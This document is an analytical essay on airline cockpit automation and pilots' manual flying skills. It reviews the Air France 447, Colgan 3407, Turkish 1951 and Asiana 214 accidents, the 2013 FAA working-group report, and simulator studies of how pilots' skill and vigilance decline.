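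Pilots still discuss the lecture on an airline pilots' forum. In a thread titled *Children of Magenta*, one contributor took its main point to be the strong tendency to correct automation errors within the automation itself. Another recalled needing a long time on the line to learn to predict what the system would do next, and then to have the discipline to go "click, click" when it did something else. These two describe the habit much as Sarter and Woods's volunteers had, though a forum is weak evidence of what most pilots believed.

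The lecture was more about pilots' readiness to fly by hand than their skill at it. A pilot who can fly well by hand may still spend the critical twenty seconds typing. Vanderburgh's remedy also assumed that pilots would be able to fly by hand after the two clicks, but researchers had done little to measure that skill by 1997.

In the late 1990s the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* reprinted the study in 1999. According to Gawron, the pilots did not think automation had gone too far, and first officers viewed it more favourably than captains did. But the pilots reported trouble selecting modes and keeping track of them. Some entered false data to make the system do what they wanted, and some had fallen asleep from boredom.

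### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

While airlines argued about when to use automation, they also renamed the role of the second pilot, who was supposed to catch its mistakes. For decades this pilot had been called the "pilot not flying". A 1999 glossary by Wiener and colleagues includes both that term and "pilot monitoring". The FAA still used the old term in its 2000 procedures circular but adopted the new one in the 2003 revision, reasoning that a role should be named for what the pilot does.

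The new name gave the second pilot a positive duty and suited a cockpit where the autopilot did most of the flying and the pilots' work was mostly monitoring. It left the captain's legal authority unchanged.

It was less clear how to carry out the duty. Randall Mumaw (2000) listed several obstacles when presenting a Boeing 747-400 simulator study that involved Sarter. The panel where pilots selected a mode was separate from the display that showed which mode was active, some modes changed without pilot action, and crews had no clear guidance on how to monitor a glass cockpit. His team wanted to know whether pilots were looking in the wrong places or looking in the right places without knowing what to expect.

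## 2009 to 2013: loss-of-control accidents and the second official review

Between February and June 2009, three airliners on scheduled flights stalled and crashed, although their engines were working and each had at least two qualified pilots in the cockpit. Safety analysts class such accidents as loss of control in flight, in which the crew fails to keep or regain control of an airborne aircraft. A fourth airliner slowed almost to a stall and hit a sea wall in 2013. All four crews lost track of their speed, but for different reasons, only some of which involved too little practice at flying by hand.

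### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls, with the one in the right-hand seat as the pilot flying. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on autopilot, in cloud near large storms. The French investigation agency BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs what happened next from recorders that had lain on the ocean floor for nearly two years.

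An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The pressure inside the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air, and the difference grows roughly with the square of the speed. Ice crystals probably entered the A330's probes faster than the heaters could melt them, and the measured pressure dropped. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, so the measured pressure difference had shrunk to about a twentieth of its true value.

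The A330 has three independent speed measurements, and its flight control computers normally use the middle one. If the measurements disagree too much, or the middle one falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law, which has no stall protection. In this accident, the computers rejected the speed data and switched to alternate law, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. On Qantas 72, eight months earlier, the computers had acted on false data and overridden the captain's inputs.

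| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, then autothrust | Pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Pitch rises to 11° within ten seconds | Pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | Near 37,000 ft and climbing; left-hand speed is valid again, at 223 knots | Pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
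| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins; angle of attack about 6° | Pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 2:11:10 | Climb ends near 38,000 ft; angle of attack 16° | Pilot flying keeps the nose up |
| 2:11:42 | Near 35,000 ft, falling at 10,000 ft a minute; angle of attack above 40° | Captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea | |

None of this required large control movements. In alternate law, moving the stick forward or back still commands a load factor, so the A330 nearly holds its path if the pilot makes no pitch input. But moving the stick sideways now controlled the surfaces directly, and the aircraft had begun to roll. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from one stop to the other to level the wings, and pulled it back at the same time. BEA suggested, among other explanations, that he had difficulty with a stick that responded differently in roll and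 pitch. The false speed also made the displayed altitude drop slightly, which may have given him a reason to raise the nose, but would hardly explain raising it to 11 degrees.

The climb, which reached 7,000 feet a minute, used up speed. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that climbs a height h slows from v₁ to v₂ according to

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh.

An A330 moving through the air at 470 knots would slow to about 390 knots after climbing 3,000 feet. Flight 447 lost more speed than that. When the autothrust disconnected, the engines stayed at a fan speed of 84% for some seconds, although level flight needed 95%.

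The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. BEA judged his instructions imprecise but good enough for the moment, and the pitch came down to about 6 degrees. The pilot monitoring then went back to reading failure messages and calling the captain. He could not feel through his sidestick that the other pilot was pulling back.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Another alarm, for departure from the selected altitude, had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. He later said, "I have the impression we have speed," and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director may also have misled him. Its bars had disappeared when the speed readings were lost, then reappeared in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400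 feet a minute. Under the procedure for unreliable speeds, crews were supposed to switch the flight director off, but neither pilot called for that procedure.

The warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong response but silenced the warning again.

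The crash of the A330 killed everyone aboard. In the last recorded second, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. Its ground speed was 107 knots, about the same as its rate of descent, so the air was meeting its wings at an angle of about 60 degrees, ignoring wind.

The accident began with a handling error, when the pilot's inputs took the aircraft out of level flight. It became unrecoverable because none of the three pilots identified the stall. The crew's monitoring worked for a few seconds and then lapsed. The aircraft's design made the situation harder to understand than it needed to be. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message to that effect. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the change of control law, in a list that kept changing. BEA found that other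 crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, and thought that crews might well do so again.

Alternate law gave the pilots more practical power than normal law does, because they could now stall the aircraft. It was less clear who was in charge. The captain had only implied that the pilot flying was his deputy, although the other co-pilot had more than twice as many flying hours. Leadership passed to the more experienced co-pilot without either of them saying so.

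It is hard to tell whether automation had worn away the co-pilots' skill. Neither had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalls took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew the warning was coming. They therefore seem more likely to have never learned the skill than to have lost it. Automation had still removed the ordinary opportunities to learn it, because airline crews cruise on autopilot. In the 30 days before the accident, the three pilots had logged 157 hours and six landings between them. An internal Air France review also described the piloting of some long-haul and newly trained pilots as "sometimes poor", which also suggests a lack of practice but is not a measurement of skill.

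### Turkish 1951, Colgan 3407 and Asiana 214

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was on approach to Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter began to read minus 8 feet, although the aircraft was at nearly 2,000 feet. The autothrottle took its height from that altimeter, so it switched to its landing mode and closed the thrust levers. The autopilot was using the right altimeter and kept following the radio beam to the runway, raising the nose as the speed fell.

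The crew had joined the beam from above and needed to lose height and speed, so idle thrust looked normal at first. Three pilots were in the cockpit because the first officer was still flying under supervision. None of them acted on the falling speed until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column near a stall, went off at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the crew had applied full thrust, the aircraft had stalled. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots.

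This accident started with the aircraft's design, which allowed one bad sensor to close the throttles in mid-air while the autopilot continued the approach. The pilots' monitoring also failed, even though the display showed the landing mode and the speed was in plain view for well over a minute. Handling mattered only at the end. Dutch investigators concluded that prompt and sustained full thrust at the first warning would have saved the aircraft.

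Two weeks earlier, on 12 February, Colgan Air 3407, a Bombardier Q400 twin-engined propeller airliner, had crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York. The crew let the speed fall while the autopilot held the altitude. When the stick shaker warned of an approaching stall, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the captain pulled the column back. The correct response is to lower the nose and add power. The crew had set the warning to come early for icing conditions, so the aircraft was still above its stalling speed, and his pull caused the stall. A second device then pushed the column forward, and he pulled against it. All 49 people aboard and one on the ground died.

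The NTSB named the captain's handling of the aircraft in response to the stick shaker as the probable cause, and listed the crew's earlier failure to monitor the speed as a contributing factor.

The Colgan accident is weak evidence that automation erodes pilots' skill, though people often cite it as an example. The Q400 had no autothrottle, so its pilots set the power by hand on every flight. The captain had failed several flight tests, so he may never have been a strong pilot, and he had only about 110 hours on the type. Colgan's simulator training had not let pilots experience the device that pushes the control column forward. Both pilots were probably tired. The accident is much better evidence about pilot selection and training, the subjects of the law that Congress passed in 2010.

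Asiana 214 is stronger evidence. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people aboard. The radio beam that guides the descent was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain with fewer than 45 hours on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was an instructor.

The 777 was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode meant for changing altitude. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. In that mode, pulling them back put the autothrottle into HOLD, in which it stays engaged but does not move the levers. He expected the autothrottle to maintain speed, but the speed fell from the intended 137 knots to little more than 100, and the crew tried to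 climb away too late. The tail struck the sea wall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

Sarter and Woods had recorded this kind of misunderstanding twenty years earlier. The NTSB criticised the complexity of the system and the way Boeing and Asiana explained it, so both the design and the pilot's understanding of it were at fault. More hand flying would not have taught the pilot what HOLD meant, but it might have made him check the speed, because pilots who regularly set thrust by hand have to do so. Landing on a clear day without the beam had become demanding for the crew. The NTSB found that Asiana emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights, and it also faulted the crew's monitoring.

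### The working group of 2013

Two months after the San Francisco crash, the FAA received the successor to its 1996 review, the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). An FAA advisory committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had jointly set up the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which wrote the report. Kathy Abbott, who had led the 1996 team, chaired the group with David McKenney of the pilots' union ALPA and Paul Railsback of the US airlines' trade association. Its members included representatives of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, as well as the university researchers Sarter and Woods.

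The group drew on more kinds of evidence than its predecessor:

- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, all involving control of the flight path or energy
- 734 reports that pilots and controllers in the United States had filed voluntarily between 2001 and 2007
- combined results from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had sat in the cockpit, and more than 2,200 written accounts of notably good or poor use of automation
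- interviews with 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation

It used only accidents whose final reports were available by July 2009, so none of the four crashes described above is among the 26, and they cannot have inflated its figures.

| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Manual-handling error | Over 60% | 16 or more |
| Reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness | 58% | 15 |
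| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | 54% | 14 |
| Inadequate training | 50% | 13 |
| Mode selection error | 27% | 7 |
| Overconfidence in automation | 27% | 7 |
| Reluctance to take over from automation | 12% | 3 |
| Too little confidence in automation | 4% | 1 |

The categories overlap, so one accident can appear in several rows. Overconfidence also featured in 15% of the 20 major incidents and 19% of the 734 voluntary reports.

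The first row covers more than clumsy flying, because the group counted wrong flap, speedbrake and power settings as handling errors. In the accidents, it found bad stall recoveries and failures to retract the speedbrakes, which the Cali crew had left extended while trying to climb over the mountain. Some pilots had failed to take control because they had not noticed that the autopilot or autothrottle was off, which is at least as much a monitoring error as a handling error.

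The figure for mode errors is less reliable, because the main text gives 27% but an appendix counts only two accidents with such errors, which would be 8%. The group cautioned that investigators may lack the data to identify these errors, since a recorder does not show what a pilot meant to select. With only 26 accidents, each one changes a result by almost four percentage points. The group also warned that its percentages do not show how often these errors occur in normal flying.

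### Relying on machines and on pilots

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group made 18 recommendations. Its summary lists 28 findings, though its covering letter gives the total as 29. The findings range from how controllers word their instructions to whether regulators have enough experts. The group credited automated systems with significant improvements in safety, efficiency and precision, but found that pilots sometimes rely on them too much and may be reluctant to intervene. It described this as "in effect, delegating authority to those systems".

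Pilots told the group that they relied on automation partly because they did not always have confidence in their own flying or the chance to practise it. Some companies also told them to prefer the automation, and the equipment was so reliable that checking it rarely seemed necessary. These causes can reinforce one another, since a pilot who avoids flying by hand for lack of confidence gets even less practice.

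But the group's first finding is that pilots frequently prevent accidents, and that the aviation system is designed to depend on them to do so. Only one in ten observed flights went as the crew had originally entered it in the FMS, and about one in five had an equipment malfunction. The group also pointed to US Airways 1549, the A320 that landed in the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. The captain's decision to ditch gave the people aboard their best chance, and the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection helped during the landing.

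Automation makes flying much safer, but some of the remaining accidents happen because pilots trusted it too much. As in 1996, nobody could calculate the net effect, but cockpit observers recorded some of the errors that never reach an accident report. Of the automation errors they recorded, 63% had no consequences, and crews caught and acted on 52% before they had any.

The observers also questioned the popular practice of having pilots call out every mode change to prevent mode confusion. Crews who made all the required calls and cross-checks still became confused. The crews who avoided confusion thought ahead about what a mode would do next and briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasised mode calls so heavily that pilots risked neglecting the flight path.

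Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skills, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines usually did not collect any. Crews did have trouble with one manoeuvre, breaking off an approach and climbing away. Only 3% of crews did this when an approach was unstable, meaning too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits. Of those who did, 98% exceeded some limit in the process, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots and instructors described the manoeuvre as very challenging, since an aircraft that is light and at high power soon reaches the altitude where it must level off. Lack of practice could explain the 98% figure, but so could the difficulty of the manoeuvre.

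The first recommendation was for standards and guidance on manual flight operations. Pilots "must be provided with opportunities" to practise, training and checks should cover manual flying directly, and company policies should support it. The group also recommended that airlines replace their automation policies with policies on flight path management. These should make clear that the pilots are responsible for the path at all times, identify suitable occasions for flying by hand, and encourage crews to tell controllers "unable" when an instruction comes too late. The group recommended that designers make systems easier for pilots to understand and, in the longer term, use fewer and simpler modes.

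The programme aimed to keep pilots able to take over, while automation still did most of the flying. The group expected autopilot and autothrottle use to grow, because new routes near airports required more precision than pilots could reliably achieve by hand. It observed that skills once typical of the job had become "basic or reversionary", meaning that pilots needed them mainly when something else was unavailable. It also thought that the total amount pilots had to know had increased. It acknowledged that accidents had become so rare that new safety spending was hard to justify on a cost-benefit basis.

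### The 92% figure

In August 2019 the United States, with Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago, submitted the paper *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* to the ICAO assembly. Citing an update to the 2013 review, the paper reported that 92% of accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2016 that involved flight path management had a manual-flying error that was "contributory or causal". It did not give the number of accidents.

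The 92% figure covers only accidents that involved managing the flight path, where handling errors are most likely to appear, and it includes errors that contributed to an accident without being its main cause. Pilots can also fly badly because of poor training, fatigue, surprise or a failed instrument, as well as from lack of practice. Colgan 3407 would meet the criteria, although its pilots controlled the power by hand on every flight. The figure therefore does not show that automation caused 92% of accidents by eroding pilots' skills.

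The share can also rise without pilots flying worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 such accidents in a period and that 60 involve a handling error. If better automated warning systems then prevent 35 of the other 40, handling errors will feature in 60 of the remaining 65 accidents, or 92%, even though the number of accidents involving them has not changed.

To show that automation was to blame, researchers would need to compare pilots who often fly by hand with similar pilots who seldom do, or follow the same pilots as their practice declines. The four governments were more careful than many people who have since quoted the number. They told ICAO that automation had enhanced safety, that the trend was "likely contributing to a lack of practice", and that skills had "potentially" degraded as a result. In their first request, they asked for a study of how widespread automation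 dependency was.

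## How much skill and vigilance pilots lost: the measurements

Researchers had compared pilots with more and less practice well before 2019, mostly in flight simulators. Their results seem to conflict unless one separates four things that can weaken independently: flying by hand, the mental work of navigating and diagnosing faults, knowledge of how the automation works, and attention while monitoring it.

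Researchers knew before the FMS existed that hand skills last longer without practice than mental skills. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on two groups they had trained to fly a simulator on instruments, one with twice as much training as the other. After four months without flying, both groups had forgotten a good deal of procedure, such as which step came next. Their control of the simulated aircraft held up much better, and any loss was too small to matter in operation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see the same pattern in American rules, which allow a pilot to fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but not to fly on instruments after six months without practice.

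Airline pilots are a different case because they fly all the time and only some of their skills go unused. They can also switch the automation off now and then, or work out in their heads what it should be doing. Casner and colleagues studied whether that was enough to maintain those skills.

### Control by hand

Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines, all paid volunteers, were tested in a NASA simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew into Memphis, which most of them did not know, with the route programmed in the flight management system. They flew the arrival three times: once with all the automation on, once by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and once by hand using raw instrument data and setting the thrust themselves. They flew the approach and the missed approach (breaking off and climbing away) only in the two manual conditions.

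The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

| Error | Autopilot | By hand, flight director and autothrottle | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
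| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: left-right beam | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: descent beam | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

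No pilot missed an altitude on the approach. Including assignments on the approach, the pilots missed 34 of 336 on raw data (10%) and 19 of 336 with the flight director (6%). The few who lost a radio beam noticed quickly and broke off the approach. The differences between conditions on the arrival and approach were not statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to detect anything smaller than a large effect.

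The only significant difference was in speed control on the missed approach, but the article's table and text are inconsistent about it. The table lists the 12 errors under raw data, as above, while the text reports more errors with the flight director. The table is more plausible, since pilots on raw data had to manage the thrust themselves during the busiest part of the flight. The arrival result is odder, because pilots made more speed errors with the autothrottle than without it, though smaller ones (15 knots on average against 42). Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when it runs without the autopilot.

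The researchers concluded that the pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were "largely intact", though somewhat rusty, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised on raw data. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but the researchers thought this was probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. All 16 remembered thorough raw-data training early in their careers, and the researchers warned that their finding might not hold for pilots who had received less of it, the generation Bainbridge had worried about in 1983.

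Michael Gillen, an A320 captain, reported worse results in *Diminishing Skills?* (2010). Thirty American airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data, without autothrottle, a map or a briefing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate and 3 meant minor deviations, promptly corrected. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for take-offs to under 2.4 for holding patterns.

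The pilots had expected to do better. All 30 agreed, about half of them strongly, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. More than three-quarters said they practised basic instrument skills often, and about as many thought those skills had declined over time. Self-reports like these are a poor substitute for measurement. Gillen notes that 43% of pilots in the Australian survey of the late 1990s said their manual skills had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft, but nobody had tested them.

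Gillen's grades measure how well the pilots flew that day. He could not tell how much skill they had lost, because he had no earlier grades for them and no comparison group from older cockpits. The grades also combine hand skill with mental skill. To fly a holding pattern without a map, a pilot has to picture the pattern, choose how to enter it, time each leg and allow for the wind. The holding pattern got the lowest grade and perhaps required the most thought of all the manoeuvres, which is roughly what we would expect from Mengelkoch's results.

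### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

To find out whether practice makes the difference, researchers have compared pilots who have had different amounts of it. In 1995 P. E. Veillette tested airline pilots who had not volunteered, and found that those used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand. In 2009 and 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues related pilots' handling in a simulator to their flying histories, and found that flying in the preceding weeks mattered more than career hours. Ebbatson suggested repeating the test with long-haul pilots and expected the effect to be stronger in them.

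A German group did this with a large European airline. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots from its A320 and A340 fleets, picked at random. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reprint the make-up of the four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
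| A320 first officers (short-haul) | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| A340 first officers (long-haul) | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| A320 captains (short-haul) | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| A340 captains (long-haul) | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

In the two middle rows, the A320 captains were older and further from flight school than the A340 first officers, but they landed about seven times as often. With all four groups, the researchers could at least partly separate the effect of recent practice from that of age and experience.

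Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in rain and gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to follow the two radio beams on raw data. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately. A pilot's fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, and recent practice predicted it significantly better than total flight hours, hours on the type, or years since flight school.

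An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), shows the size of the gap better. It compared only the extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. Licensing standards allowed a deviation of one dot on the display's scale. On a typical descent beam, a dot is about 0.35 degrees, or roughly 110 feet at three nautical miles from the runway, where the aircraft should be about 1,000 feet up. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limit on at least one beam. A difference that wide could still arise by chance about 7% of the time. The deviations themselves are much firmer evidence. The captains' typical error was about two and a half times the first officers' from side to side, and more than twice theirs vertically. Most of these 57 pilots seem to be among the later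 paper's 126, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

The long-haul pilots may have tolerated small errors to save effort. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar analysed how the 126 pilots flew and found that long-haul pilots were more inclined to leave a steady error uncorrected, while short-haul pilots kept making small corrections. But a preliminary analysis had found that long-haul captains moved the sidestick more than short-haul first officers did, and more often in pitch and roll at once, which instructors advise against on these aircraft. The captains therefore seem to have worked harder for a worse result. However, the A340 is over four times as heavy as the A320 and may need different stick movements, even though Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

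This difference between the aircraft is the study's main weakness. Another is that both fleets had highly automated cockpits. The title blames automation, but the study compared pilots who land often with pilots who seldom do. Pilots on long flights make few landings in any aircraft. Automation reduces their practice further by taking over the hours between take-off and landing, but the study did not measure by how much. Veillette's comparison is closer to a test of automation itself.

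### Can both results be right?

Casner and colleagues found hand-flying skills largely intact in pilots of a long-haul aircraft, while Haslbeck and Hörmann found them eroded. Casner's team tested whether pilots stayed within broad limits, and Haslbeck's tested whether one group flew less precisely than another. The findings are compatible, because a pilot can be clearly less precise than a colleague and still land safely.

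The Memphis and Munich studies also used different standards. In Memphis, pilots were marked down only if the needle reached the end of its scale, normally two dots, so a pilot who drifted a dot and a half would have passed there but failed in Munich. The Memphis sample was also small: two of 16 pilots lost the descent beam on raw data, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

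Finally, Casner's pilots had volunteered, and pilots who doubt their flying are less likely to offer it for inspection. Haslbeck's group had the airline roster pilots for the experiment to avoid this. (In the 2014 comparison, two captains who reported sick had to be replaced by volunteers.)

Gillen, however, found no significant difference between pilots of large and small airliners, who differ in how many landings they make much as the German groups did. He thought the large-aircraft pilots' longer experience of old cockpits had made up for making fewer landings. That is possible, but with 12 pilots in one group, 18 in the other and a five-point scale, he could easily have missed a real difference. The German researchers recorded deviations continuously and had about four times as many pilots, so their result deserves more weight.

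Hand control therefore seems to lose precision without practice, well before most pilots become unable to fly an approach. No one has measured how this happens over time. These studies all compared different pilots at one moment instead of following the same pilots as their landings became rarer.

### Navigating and diagnosing

Casner's pilots had much more trouble when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the FMS and had them navigate with VOR beacons, so the pilots had to read the chart, tune each station, set the course and notice when the next step was due.

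| Task without the FMS | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keeping assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Respecting the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, as the first two rows show, and they held their speeds perfectly, but they forgot to look at the chart again and check what came next. Four pilots read out an altitude they were supposed to descend to but did not descend, which is why the average altitude error was 4,686 feet. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, which on a real flight in cloud can kill everyone aboard.

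None of the 16 pilots practised this kind of navigation on the line, though all had learned it. The FMS usually does the job well, but when it steers to the wrong beacon, as at Cali, the crew needs the same habit of picturing where the aircraft is and looking ahead.

The researchers then made instruments fail without telling the pilots. They had secretly disabled the system that normally announces such faults and told the co-pilot, who was working with them, not to point anything out. In two failures, only the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, and correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, every airspeed reading was false.

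| Pilots out of 16 who | Slow altimeter | Skewed heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost everyone noticed a problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude.

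The airspeed failure resembles what the crew of Air France 447 faced. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stick shaker warned of a stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two stall warnings, while the other half triggered between 4 and 13.

On a real flight, the alerting system and a helpful colleague would probably have prevented many of these errors, so the figures are a poor guide to how often crews make them. They do suggest how much crews depend on that help. Whether the pilots had lost the skill is less certain. Thirteen of the 16 said they had once had considerable training in puzzling instrument readings, but nobody had tested them at the time. Those who at least sometimes practised such failures in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner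 and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn those cases rather than how to work out an unfamiliar one. If so, more of the same training would not help much.

### Knowledge of the automation

A pilot also has to remember how the automation works. Sarter and Woods had found gaps in this knowledge among pilots who used the equipment every week. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a Honeywell study for the FAA, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens when pilots stop using it. They put 24 A320 and Boeing 737 pilots through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had been away from airline flying for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months.

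The pilots who had been away remembered how an aircraft behaves, what a normal climb or descent looks like, and the terrain around Phoenix. They had more trouble with the FMS and the autopilot's modes. They often knew what information they wanted but could not find the page it was on. Three of the eight pilots who had been away longest took off without switching on the flight director, and two of them had to ask the other pilot where the switch was. One pilot described having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance", which would also describe many of Gillen's volunteers.

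The pilots who had been away longest also chatted 64% less with the other pilot than current pilots did. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but Lubold and colleagues thought these pilots might have been mildly overloaded. When a controller asked for a quick climb, pilots who had been away took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act.

But current pilots were no better than those who had spent time away at programming a holding pattern, which half of all 24 pilots did incorrectly. Flying regularly evidently keeps pilots in practice with the parts of the system they use often. Few flights need a holding pattern, so a pilot can be fully current on the aircraft and still be out of practice at programming one.

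There were only four pilots for each aircraft type and length of absence, and the groups differed in age. The clearest result was that 737 pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer than current pilots to set up the cockpit and brief the departure. But the current 737 pilots averaged 48 years old, while those away longest averaged nearly 65. The A320 groups were closer in age, and their times did not differ significantly.

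Eleven of the pilots who had been away were tested again five months later, making this one of the few studies to test the same people twice. They were slower at reviewing the flight papers, and some forgot settings they had remembered the first time. In a test of mental arithmetic, a controller asked them to climb from 26,000 feet to 32,000 within three minutes, and three of the five who agreed reportedly misjudged the rate of climb they needed. The researchers give the right answer as 1,666 feet a minute, but climbing 6,000 feet in three minutes requires 2,000. If they marked the pilots against their own figure, some of the errors may not have been errors. No group that had kept flying was retested, so it is also unclear how much of the change was due to the extra months away.

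This evidence concerns time away from flying, so it does not support the usual complaint about automation. Pilots who fly with automation every day practise this kind of knowledge, even while their manual flying skills fade.

### Attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the best-known experiments on trusting automation too much in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people who were not airline crews operated a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered to stay on a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

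The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at catching what the routine missed. That group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so relaxing because the machine was good does not fully explain the effect. The changes in reliability seem to have kept the other group checking.

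When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very well, whether or not the system's reliability varied. That is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's half-hour limit, which Bainbridge had relied on. In this experiment people could watch a system for half an hour if they had nothing else to do, but they stopped watching when other work competed for their attention, as the crew of Eastern 401 had.

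The experiment does not show how often airline pilots behave this way. Its automation failed far more often than a real autopilot does, and the sessions were short. Airline pilots spend years with equipment that almost never fails, which might make them more complacent, but they also have training, a colleague, and a much stronger reason to pay attention.

In cruise, too little work is more often a problem than too much. About every two minutes during the 747 sessions, an experimenter asked the pilots to classify what they were thinking about: the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated to it. With the autopilot on, 20.0% of their thoughts were unrelated. This fell to 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 6.9% on raw data. In a companion study from the same sessions, reported on by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots' minds sometimes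 wandered during uneventful periods, when automation was supposed to free them to plan ahead.

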